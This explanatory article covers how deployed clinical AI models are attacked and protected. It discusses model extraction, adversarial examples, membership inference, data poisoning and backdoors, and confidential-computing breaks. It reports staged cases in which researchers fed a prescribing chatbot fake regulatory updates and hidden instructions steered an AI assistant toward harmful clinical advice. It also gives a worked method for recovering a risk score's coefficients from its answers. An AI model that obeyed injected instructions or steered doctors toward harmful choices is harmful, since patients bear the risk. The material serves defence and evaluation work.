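# Protecting deployed clinical AI models by hiding their parameters and validating their data

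## What a deployed clinical model exposes, and to whom

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) models read medical images, estimate risks and draft notes. One early product, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and gives a result without a specialist having to read the images. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, counts its validation as a milestone between research and regulated use. Other models use laboratory results, vital signs and health record entries to estimate the chance that a patient will get worse, return to hospital or die. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, regard such risk prediction as a natural use of the technology because so many medical decisions depend on what is likely to happen next.

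Whoever deploys a clinical model has to protect it in two ways. The first is to hide its parameters, so that users get the model's answers but not the learned numbers that produce them. The second is to validate the data and files the answers depend on, because a well-hidden model can still give wrong answers if someone has altered its training records, its incoming scans or its own file.

### Parameters, and what surrounds them

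Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a model learned in training. Take an invented score for the risk that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days:

log-odds = −4 + 0.03 × age + 0.8 × diabetes + 0.5 × admissions in the past year

Diabetes counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. For a 70-year-old with diabetes and one earlier admission, the sum is −4 + 2.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.6, and the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^0.6), gives a risk of 35%. If the hospital flags everyone above 30%, the screen shows "high risk". For the same patient without diabetes, the sum is −1.4 and the risk is 20%, so the screen shows no flag.

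The four parameters and the formula are the whole model. Anyone who has them can compute the score on a laptop and work out which entries would move a patient's score across the threshold. A neural network that reads X-rays has millions of parameters, too many to calculate with by hand, but an attacker who has the file can do the same thing with a computer.

Besides its parameter file, a deployed model exposes its answers, which go to every user and often include more than a finding. Many systems add a confidence score, such as the 35% above. Some add an explanation, such as a heat map showing which part of the X-ray most affected the answer, or a list of the factors that raised the risk. For the invented score, an explanation that diabetes added 0.8 to the sum would directly reveal a parameter.

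Live inputs (the scans, laboratory values and notes of current patients) pass through several other systems before they reach the model, and anyone who can write to one of those systems can change what arrives. Training data normally stay with the developer, but they leave traces in the model's parameters and therefore in its answers. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that developers of AI systems in general keep retraining them, partly on data from daily operation. If a clinical model is retrained this way, a false record among today's inputs can end up in the next version's training set.

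### Where the software runs

Who can access each part depends mainly on which machine does the computing. The table compares four common arrangements. Contracts and settings vary, so each entry describes the usual case.

| Deployment | Parameter file | Answers | Live inputs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web calculator | Every visitor, if the page computes the score in the browser; otherwise the site's operator | Anyone, without an account | Visitors type in whatever they like | The operator changes the page |
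| Vendor's cloud service | The vendor's staff and the hosting company | Customers with an account | Leave the hospital for the vendor's servers | The vendor changes the model for all customers at once |
| Server inside the hospital | The hospital's administrators, the vendor's support staff and any intruder who gets that far | Hospital staff | Stay on the hospital's network | The vendor delivers a file and the hospital installs it |
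| Software on a device | Whoever holds the device and can read its storage | Whoever holds the device | Stay on the device unless it uploads them | The vendor sends them; devices that are offline fall behind |

The two middle rows show a trade-off between keeping patient data private and hiding parameters. Moving a model from the vendor's cloud to a hospital's own server keeps patients' scans in the building, but it puts the parameter file on a machine that the vendor does not control. Parameters are even harder to hide on devices, since one careless or curious owner among thousands is enough to expose them. Hiding a web calculator's parameters may be pointless, because the developers of many risk scores publish the coefficients in a journal so that other doctors can check them.

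### Three levels of access

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read the answers. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box access more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture.

Black-box access can be continuous, returning a number such as a probability, or hard-label, returning only the predicted class. Someone who enters the patient above twice, once with diabetes and once without, sees 35% and 20% under continuous access and can calculate how much diabetes affects the prediction. Under hard-label access, the same person sees a flag with diabetes but not without, and learns only that the threshold lies between the two probabilities. Withholding the number makes attacks harder but not impossible.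 NIST lists several methods that need only labels.

Real attackers often have partial knowledge of the model, which NIST calls gray-box knowledge. They may know the architecture but not the parameters, for example when a vendor builds its product on a published network, or they may have data that resemble the training data. Such data are common in medicine, where any large hospital has its own archive of chest X-rays.

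### Four attacks

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. The attacker sends many inputs, collects the answers and fits a new model to the pairs. A company with an ordinary customer account could send its own archive of X-rays to a competitor's cloud service and train a model on the findings that come back. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that this closely resembles knowledge distillation, a routine technique developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. The two differ in whether the model's owner has given permission, and many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service.

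An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can compute which small changes to the pixels affect its output most. Without the parameters, an attacker may still estimate those changes from repeated queries, or make the altered image on a surrogate model (one the attacker owns) and rely on transfer, the tendency of such images to fool other models too. For example, an attacker could alter a photograph of a damaged retina so that screening software classifies it as healthy, even though it looks unchanged to an ophthalmologist.

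Membership inference means working out from a model whether a particular person's data helped to train it. In the usual method, as Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains "shadow" models on records whose membership is known, observes how their answers differ between records inside and outside the training set, and looks for the same difference in the target model's answers. If a developer trained the model only on patients with one illness, membership reveals a person's diagnosis. *Nature* published a study of this danger, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, in June 2026. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 학습 의료 데이터, 사이버 공격에 전방위 취약*, reported the study's warning that an attack could expose the identity of people whose data train medical models. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, stressed that the confidence of an answer can reveal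 whose record was in the training set.

Data poisoning means planting false or altered records in the training data to change what the model learns. The attacker needs some way to write to those data, such as an account at a hospital that contributes images. NIST describes a variant for federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together by exchanging updates to its parameters and a dishonest participant can send a malicious update. *Veneno digital* (Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of 41 studies that between 100 and 500 manipulated images among millions could be enough to poison a model, which could then fail for one group of patients while staying accurate for everyone else. The article is a newspaper summary of research and cites no case reported by a hospital, so the figure reflects what researchers think is feasible.

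None of the four attacks requires the parameters in principle. Extraction assumes the attacker lacks them, and poisoning requires access to the training data instead. Adversarial examples and membership inference can each be carried out using the model's internals or only its answers, as the overview of attackers' capabilities by Kiribuchi and colleagues shows. Hiding the parameters rules out the most direct way to make an adversarial example and the versions of membership inference that read the internals.

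One attack can also make another easier. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of these connections, cite work in which extraction helped attackers recover training data and make adversarial examples, and other work in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference. An attacker who extracts a good copy has white-box access to that copy, however well the vendor protects the original. But Wang and Luan also cite an experiment in which a backdoor, a hidden trigger created by poisoning, made later extraction less effective.

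### Attackers and their motives

A competitor wants the model, or the years of data and labelling behind it, without paying for them, and could get them through the interface or from someone who used to work for the developer. National Law Review's *Patent Infringement Lawsuit Alleges "Piracy" of AI-Driven Medical Technology* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 lawsuit by Heartflow, which builds three-dimensional models of patients' hearts. Heartflow alleges that a former consultant used its trade secrets and confidential information to found its rival Cleerly while he was still bound by his contract. Cleerly rejects the claims. Limiting queries to a model would not prevent the kind of leak Heartflow alleges.

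Insiders can also act alone. A hospital administrator or a contractor at the vendor may have white-box access as part of the job, as well as write access to data or updates. An insider is therefore the only attacker who may be able to carry out all four attacks.

If an insurer pays for a procedure when software confirms the finding, a fraudulent biller can alter or substitute a scan to support a claim for treatment the patient did not need. An extortionist might threaten to name patients whose records an attack has shown to be in the training data, or claim to have poisoned a model and demand money to reveal where. The second threat can work even as a bluff if the hospital cannot check it. Both kinds of attacker are plausible, but neither is documented.

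### Incidents and demonstrations

Outside medicine, people have attacked AI systems for money. NIST recounts that ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify claims for unemployment benefit, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimization common in the research literature. A hospital that prepares only for invisible noise in its scans may therefore miss simpler kinds of tampering.

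The clinical cases that have drawn press attention are of another kind, because researchers staged them:

- Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes a test of Doctronic, whose system renews certain prescriptions in a pilot in Utah. Researchers fed the chatbot fake regulatory updates, after which it accepted a standard opioid dose three times the typical one.
- The security firm Mindgard tested Heidi, an AI scribe in use in New Zealand. In the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, the vendor calls Mindgard's account an overclaim and states that no patient data leaked. Health NZ, the national health service, speaks of a minor issue confined to one test session.
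- Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* covers a demonstration by the firm Eclypsium, whose engineers changed a model's parameters in the memory of a running server. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took under a minute, but it required a foothold on the management network and certain protections switched off.

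None of these is a confirmed attack on a clinical model during patient care. The first two also fall outside the four attacks above because the testers manipulated a chatbot through its text input, which Kiribuchi and colleagues would class as prompt injection.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety, because a competent attack might go unnoticed. Vega Barbas and colleagues argue that ordinary quality checks cannot detect a well-made poisoning, and that finding one would require comparing thousands of patients across hospitals, which privacy law restricts. Doctors may not notice either. In a randomized experiment, Barrit, Salvagno, Corriero and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians work through anonymized neurocritical-care cases with an AI assistant. Each physician used the same model under two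 sets of hidden instructions, one that steered towards the correct options and one that steered towards harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% under the first and 49% under the second. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and experience gave no clear protection. This is a preprint about staged cases, but it is evidence against relying on doctors alone to catch an attack. The instructions that steer a conversational model also need protection, since changing them was enough to cause the harm in this experiment.

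### What hashes and signatures show

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures are two standard tools for detecting changes to a file. A hash is a short fingerprint of the file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. A hospital can compute the hash of the model file it received and compare it with the one the manufacturer published, but this check fails if an intruder replaces both the file and the published hash. A digital signature addresses this weakness. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. As long as the private key stays private, a valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

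This is integrity validation, and it can detect only changes made after signing. If poisoned images entered the training set in March and the manufacturer signed the finished model in June, the signature is still valid. Innocent errors made before signing, such as a batch of X-rays labelled with the wrong diagnosis, also go undetected. Catching those requires data quality assurance, which means checking that the data are correct, complete and representative whether or not anyone tampered with them. Checking the stored file also misses changes to the parameters in working memory, because they don't alter the file's hash. Eclypsium's engineers made such changes on an Nvidia platform, and an Nvidia spokesperson said that strong memory-access protections can block them.

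The table below lists each attack with the measures meant to stop it, and a fifth row covers tampering. The measures for extraction and membership inference come from Kiribuchi and colleagues, and those for adversarial examples come from NIST. NIST cautions that the evidence for defences in this field is mostly that they have worked in tests so far, and that they have no general proof of security.

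| Attack | Least access the attacker needs | What hiding the parameters does | Other measures meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Many queries | Forces the attacker to work from answers | Hard labels only; monitoring for suspicious query patterns; small distortions of the answers; watermarks that help to prove copying afterwards |
| Adversarial examples | Control of an input, plus queries or a surrogate model | Removes the direct calculation; leaves queries and transfer | Training on adversarial examples with correct labels; averaging answers over noisy copies of the input; formal verification |
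| Membership inference | Queries, and the record in question | Blocks the versions that read the model's internals | Answers without confidence scores; training that avoids memorizing records; differential privacy (calibrated noise that limits any one person's influence on a result) |
| Data poisoning | A way to add or change training records | Nothing, if the attacker can write to the data | Control over who can contribute data; screening records before training; hashes and signatures to protect the set after screening |
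| Tampering with the model file or its copy in memory | Write access to the storage or the server | Little, if the attacker can still overwrite the numbers | Signature check whenever the software loads the file; memory-access protections |

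## Keeping the parameters secret

### Deciding whether the parameters are worth hiding

Hiding parameters makes sense only if outsiders don't already have them and can't easily get them. If a risk score's developers published its coefficients in a journal, a hospital that uses the score loses nothing by showing the formula on screen, where staff can check a result by hand, and it can spend its effort on checking the inputs. Hiding the coefficients of an unpublished score gives little protection if there are only a handful, because a user can work them out from the score's outputs.

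Models fine-tuned from public weights are harder to keep secret. Fine-tuning means taking a network that someone else has trained and training it further on one's own data. Suppose a vendor takes ResNet-50, a widely used image network, leaves its 23.5 million public parameters unchanged and trains only a new last layer that recognises 14 findings on chest X-rays. That layer has 2,048 × 14 weights plus 14 constants, for a total of 28,686 parameters, or about 0.12% of the model. An attacker who guesses the base network already has the rest. The vendor can instead retrain all the layers, which changes most of the parameters, but the attacker still knows the architecture and the starting point.

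Secrecy protects more when a model was trained from scratch on years of labelled scans, because a competitor without the parameters would have to repeat all of that work.

### Choosing where the model runs

The simplest way to hide parameters is to keep the model on the vendor's server. The hospital sends a scan and receives only the answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an interface reveals neither architecture nor parameters but still leaves room for model extraction. Some of the vendor's staff can also still read the parameters, and perhaps so can the company whose machines the vendor rents.

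In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies on the security of language models offered as services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that healthcare, finance and government commonly run models in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The vendor's file for a clinical model is therefore often stored on someone else's machine.

Concealment is even weaker on phones and medical devices. The manufacturer can encrypt the model file, but the software has to contain or fetch the key, and the parameters are normally readable in memory while the model runs. The owner of a portable ultrasound unit can study it for months without any server recording the attempts. Zhao and colleagues also cite attacks that use electromagnetic emissions or the timing of the processor's cache against models in edge devices. One successful attack exposes the model used in every unit sold, and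 an update can't recover the stolen copy. A manufacturer can move part of the model to a server, but the device then needs a connection. If the whole model stays on the device, it is safest to treat the parameters as public.

Ordinary federated learning shares the model's parameters with every participant by design. In each round, a coordinating server sends the whole current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it on its own records and returns the changes, and the server averages them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method for adding up the changes, hides each hospital's contribution from the server, but the hospitals still receive the whole model, and only a contract stops them from keeping a copy.

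Some designs avoid sending the shared model back. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), three participants trained networks on their own tissue images, reduced each image to a summary of 768 numbers and encrypted the summaries. The server kept its classifier and ran it on the encrypted summaries to produce encrypted predictions. Each round of local training took 11.15 seconds on average, and encryption added 0.73 seconds, not counting the server's work. The participants still hold the networks that make the summaries, so the design hides only the last stage of the model.

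### Encrypting the file and guarding the key

Wherever the model runs, its owner can encrypt the stored model file with a standard cipher such as AES, using a data key. A key management service then encrypts the data key with a second key, the master key, which it often keeps in tamper-resistant hardware. The owner can store the encrypted data key next to the model file. When the server starts, it proves its identity to the service, which checks the access rules, logs the request and returns the decrypted data key. The server then decrypts the model into its memory. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, encrypts the connection when the model is sent between machines.

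These protections add almost no delay. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a limit of about 13.9 gigabytes per second for AES on a single core of an Intel server processor. At that rate, decrypting a 100-megabyte model takes about 7 milliseconds.

If the parameters are encrypted, someone who gets them from a stolen disk, a lost backup or an intercepted download can't use them without the key. The protection fails if someone has left the key in the source code or in the same backup. It also fails if the access rules are too loose, because an intruder who can run any program on the server may then be able to request the key as the model's own software does. Losing the master key locks the owner out too, so the owner needs a separately guarded backup of it.

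Encryption doesn't protect a model's parameters from people who can decrypt them or find an unencrypted copy. Copies tend to accumulate during development on test servers, on laptops, and in the checkpoints that training software saves every few hours. Crash reports can also contain parameters if they include the contents of memory. The owner has to find these copies and either delete them or protect them under the same rules as the deployed model. It helps to let only the model's server software decrypt the file, and to have different administrators manage the storage and the keys so that neither can read the file alone. Vendor engineers who need access for a repair can get it for a few hours, with a log that someone else reviews. A digital signature on the file helps detect tampering but doesn't keep the parameters secret.

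### Protecting the parameters while the model runs

Once the server has decrypted the model, an administrator can normally read the parameters from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that neither the host's operating system nor its administrators hold. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way. NVIDIA extends the protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a large neural network's arithmetic.

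Before sending the model to such a machine, the vendor uses remote attestation to check that the protection is real. The hardware computes a hash of the software it loads at startup and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The vendor's key service compares the signed hash with that of the approved software and releases the model's decryption key only if they match. The server then decrypts the model inside the protected memory. A vendor can therefore install a model on a hospital's own server, where an intruder with an administrator's password sees only encrypted memory.

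Attestation proves what code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is correct, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system. If a bug in the approved software lets users download the model file, the hardware won't stop them. It also won't stop anyone from training a copy on the model's answers.

Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested language models on NVIDIA's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used an H100 on a rented cloud server. Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200. In the table, throughput is the amount of text a server produces per second.

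| Test | Hardware and task | Cost of switching protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering | 4–8% less throughput, with a smaller loss for large batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, answering, 7-billion-parameter model | 21.8% longer wait for the first word; 15.0% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, answering, 30-billion-parameter model | 27.8% longer wait; 17.5% less throughput |
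| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, well-tuned software | About 1–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, answering, standard software | 30–40% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, protected throughput, whereas the table divides by throughput in normal operation. They found that the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without, and they suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a first guess.

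Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown to communication between the main processor and the GPU. The arithmetic on the GPU took no longer than usual, but each instruction to the GPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a simulated language model that sent 181 instructions for every step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software bundled the instructions into one package, each step took only 1.04 times as long.

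Their affiliation is Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology, so the 1–3% figure should be independently confirmed. All three teams tested language models. An X-ray classifier exchanges different amounts of data with the GPU, so a hospital would have to measure the slowdown on its own model. The tests also measured only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and Wang and colleagues ran their machine with Secure Boot, which checks startup software, switched off.

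### How researchers have broken the hardware

In 2025, two groups showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection cheaply by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current server processors encrypt memory, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the traffic can therefore recognise repeats, even though they can't read the data directly.

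In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used these repeats to steal the key a machine uses to prove it is genuine. When an Intel processor signed with that key, it fetched values from a small table in memory. The researchers worked out what each encrypted entry looked like and noted which ones the processor fetched. Each fetch revealed a few bits of the key, and a single signature was enough to recover it. Earlier work had priced such equipment at around $170,000, but this team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the operating system, which a server's operator already has.

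They stole the key from a fully updated Intel server and could use it to sign false attestation reports for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, while their own GPU work ran without protection. A vendor whose key service accepts any valid report would release its model to such a machine.

For the other attack, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven built an interposer for less than 50 euros. The interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address.

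AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for this attack because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP covers. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing chips, and they expect the attack to keep working for the foreseeable future. Some operators now release secrets only to processors they know to be in a secure building.

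*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip, then read out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. NVIDIA's protection is exposed to such flaws too, because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, it builds on Intel's or AMD's protection and inherits their trust assumptions.

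For a clinical vendor, the value of confidential computing depends on who physically controls the machine. In a guarded cloud data centre, it keeps parameters from the cloud company's remote administrators and from network intruders. On a hospital's own server, it still protects against remote access, but a disgruntled employee with access to the server room could attempt the interposer attack. It is weakest where the vendor's main worry is the customer itself, such as a rival that buys the product to take it apart.

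### Computing on encrypted inputs

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. The hospital encrypts a scan and sends it to the vendor's server, which runs the model on the encrypted scan and returns an encrypted answer. The hospital then decrypts the answer with a key it never shared. The parameters usually stay readable on the vendor's server. The method protects patients' data from the vendor and indirectly helps to hide the parameters, because a hospital unwilling to send out readable scans no longer has to demand a local copy of the model.

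Its main drawback is time:

- In *FHEON* (2025), a prediction took 403 seconds with ResNet-20, a small image network, and 1,594 seconds with the larger ResNet-34. The work needed 20 to 26 gigabytes of memory. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.2% for the smaller network and from 76.5% to 74.4% for the larger one.
- Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, brought ResNet-20 down to 25.7 seconds with a GPU and a slow internet connection.
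- Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NPUFHE*, needed 9.87 seconds for the same network on an AI accelerator from Huawei's Ascend series.

The last two results are for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Many X-ray networks take images of 224 by 224, which have 49 times as many pixels. Ten seconds per scan might be fast enough for a radiologist who reads the scan an hour later, but none of these tests showed that speed for a clinical network of realistic size.

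The slowness comes largely from the noise that every calculation on encrypted numbers adds. The server has to remove this noise before it corrupts the answer, using a slow step called bootstrapping. In an existing system that Biswas and colleagues examined, bootstrapping took 63% to 82% of the time. They avoid bootstrapping by dividing the work between the server and the hospital's computer. The server does each layer's multiplications and additions and sends back the encrypted results. The hospital's computer decrypts them, applies the simple functions that come between layers, then encrypts the results and returns them for the next layer.

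This speeds things up but puts the parameters at risk again, because the hospital could reconstruct them from the intermediate results it now sees. The server therefore shuffles each layer's results in a secret order. According to Biswas and colleagues, a dishonest hospital can then learn at most each layer's parameters in scrambled order. That still reveals a lot, because reordering the units within a layer doesn't change a network's answers as long as the neighbouring layers match. In a stricter version, the server also undoes the shuffling of the inputs, and the hospital learns only how often each parameter value occurs. A vendor using such a system to protect its model should insist on the stricter version.

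A hospital can't add either kind of protection to a vendor's service without the vendor's help. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect customers of language models from the provider, and all ten need the provider's cooperation. Eight of them use cryptography to run the model, and researchers had demonstrated only two of those eight on models with at least 7 billion parameters.

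### Planning for a leak

An owner who learns that the parameters have leaked should first replace the keys and passwords that gave access to them. This stops further downloads but doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted. An owner who kept the key service's logs can then use them to find which version leaked and through whose account.

A fingerprint can help prove theft. The developer trains the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret input, and a rival product that gives the same answer is probably a copy. Zhou and colleagues describe this method for language models. If each customer receives a version with a different fingerprint, the answer also shows whose copy leaked.

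A parameter leak does not make the model less accurate, so it is not by itself a reason to withdraw a useful tool from doctors. But it changes what an attacker can do with an input, so the hospital may want to tighten its checks on incoming scans or have a second reader confirm results where fraud would be profitable. The leak may also expose patients in the training set, because an attacker can now run membership inference on the parameters themselves. Their privacy has to be protected before release, for example by using differential privacy during training or by converting the finished model into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays meant to reveal less about the training data.

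### Whether parameters can serve as a key

Keeping a model's parameters secret makes it harder to copy. A thief who can download the parameter file has a perfect copy within minutes, whereas one who has to reconstruct the model from its answers needs queries, data and time, and may leave traces in the logs. The strongest attacks also start from the parameters, so hiding them makes every later step harder.

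Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of protection. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, which users must be able to change at will. Modern ciphers follow his principle. Anyone can read how AES works, and thousands of people have looked for weaknesses in it. Secret designs get less scrutiny and are slow to replace once they leak.

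Making a model's architecture public and treating its parameters as the key does not satisfy the principle, because parameters make a poor key. An attacker who has a large collection of messages and their encrypted versions still has no practical way to calculate an AES key. But a model's answers are useful because they depend on its parameters, so they also reveal information about them. Two answers from the invented readmission score were enough to work out its parameter for diabetes.

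Replacing stolen parameters is an even bigger problem. A new key is a random number that a computer can generate instantly. New parameters require retraining the model and revalidating it on patients' data, and hospitals, and in some cases a regulator, have to accept the new version. A new key also makes the old one useless for new messages, but the thief loses little when a model is retrained, because the new version has learned from much the same data to give much the same answers. The thief can still use the stolen version as a competing product or as a surrogate for preparing adversarial examples.

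Secret parameters are therefore more like a trade secret than a key, because they are worth guarding but can't be made secret again after a leak. Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to the encryption around the file. For the model itself, it suggests testing patient safety on the assumption that the attacker has the parameters, and treating secrecy as an additional delay. Zhou and colleagues also want testers to give the attacker full knowledge of a defence. They cite work on language models in which researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past all of them. Success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the original tests had mostly found rates near zero.

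### What secrecy costs outside researchers

Doctors need evidence about a clinical model from people who did not build it, and hidden parameters limit what those people can check. The standard for reporting such models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Its organisers drew up the list through two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting, after systematic reviews had found many such studies incompletely reported and at high risk of bias.

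Under Item 22, authors should give enough detail about the model for others to obtain predictions for new patients and evaluate it independently. They can do this with a formula, code, a saved model file or an interface, and they should state any restrictions, such as that the model is proprietary. Under the expanded checklist, authors who can't release the model for commercial reasons should say so clearly and give the conditions for access. A vendor can therefore follow the guideline without publishing any parameters. But if a paper only declares its model proprietary and offers no access, outsiders can't evaluate the model.

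A researcher at another hospital can check a good deal with access only to the model's answers. They can run the model on past patients, compare its predictions with what happened, and see whether it does worse for women or for people over 80. Finding out why is harder. With the parameters, the researcher could trace which parts of the image drive an answer, and might find that the model relies on a mark from one hospital's scanner rather than on the lung. They could also test the strongest attacks on the model before a criminal uses them.

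Measures against model extraction can hinder even the simpler checks. An evaluator who sends 50,000 archived X-rays in a week looks much like a competitor training a copy, and limiting queries or withholding probabilities affects both. Without probabilities, outside evaluators can't check whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill.

A hidden model can also change without notice after the evaluation. Zhou and colleagues describe a statistical test that compares a language model's answers with those of a reference copy. Using an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected typical alterations with a median power of 77.4%. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, so they can only compare its current answers with answers they saved earlier. This can show that something has changed, but not whether the model they started with was the one the researchers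 evaluated.

A vendor can let outsiders examine or test its model without publishing the parameters. It can let an auditor examine them on the vendor's own machine, under a contract that protects the file but leaves the auditor free to publish the findings. Or it can supply an encrypted copy that runs in a TEE at the researcher's hospital, where the vendor doesn't see the patients' data. The researcher can then run many more queries than a public interface allows, but can't see the parameters or other internals. In either case the auditor can record the hash of the file, and hospitals can later check it against the hash of the file they run. A vendor that chooses and pays its own auditor still has a conflict of interest, and everyone else has to take the auditor's word. Hospitals can best negotiate such access, including who picks the auditor, before they sign the purchase contract.

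## Recovering a risk score's parameters and training patients from its answers

### Three answers, three parameters

Doctors use many risk scores through a web form. The doctor types in a few values, the server computes a probability, and the page shows the result but not the formula. If the score is a logistic regression, like the readmission score earlier, a handful of answers is enough to work out every parameter.

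A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the patient's features into a probability p. The logit function reverses the conversion:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of features, w the list of coefficients, and b the intercept, a constant that the score adds for everyone. If two patients differ only in feature j, everything else in their sums cancels when one subtracts one logit from the other. The coefficient is then the difference between the logits divided by the difference in the feature:

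w_j = (logit(p) − logit(p′)) / (x_j − x′_j)

Suppose a hidden score has b = −3, a coefficient of 0.04 per year of age and one of 0.8 per unit of a blood marker. An outsider who knows none of this enters three invented patients:

| Age | Marker | Probability shown | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.201 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.646 | 0.602 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.731 | 1.000 |

The first two rows give the age coefficient, (0.602 − 0.201) / 10 = 0.040. The first and last give the marker coefficient, 1.000 − 0.201 = 0.80. Subtracting 60 × 0.040 and 0.80 from the first logit leaves −3.0, the intercept.

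Rounding the answers gives only limited protection. If the form shows 55%, 65% and 73%, the same calculation gives about 0.042, 0.79 and −3.10. The outsider can reduce the error by choosing patients further apart in age. For patients aged 30 and 90 with a marker of 1, the form shows 27% and 80%, which gives an age coefficient of 0.0397, because the rounding error is spread over 60 years instead of 10.

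Limiting the number of queries doesn't help, because 22 well-chosen queries are enough to recover a score with 21 coefficients and an intercept. A doctor could send that many in a morning of ordinary work.

Showing only a label instead of the risk itself protects the parameters better. Suppose the form flags everyone above 50%. By trying different ages, the outsider finds that the flag appears at 55 when the marker is 1 and at 35 when it is 2, so one unit of the marker counts as much as 20 years of age. But multiplying all three parameters by ten would produce the same flags, so the outsider can learn the parameters' proportions but not their size. The drawback is that the doctor no longer sees whether a flagged patient's risk is 51% or 95%.

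### The attack on LORIS

Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient formula to a real score, LORIS, in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*. LORIS predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immune checkpoint blockade, a kind of immunotherapy. It is a logistic regression on six features: age, cancer type, earlier systemic treatment, the blood protein albumin, the ratio of two types of white blood cell, and the number of mutations in the tumour. Anyone can use it through a form on a US government website.

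The form returns a rounded probability of response instead of the raw score. LORIS's developers had defined a curve that maps scores to probabilities, so the researchers inverted it to get approximate scores and calculated the coefficients from those.

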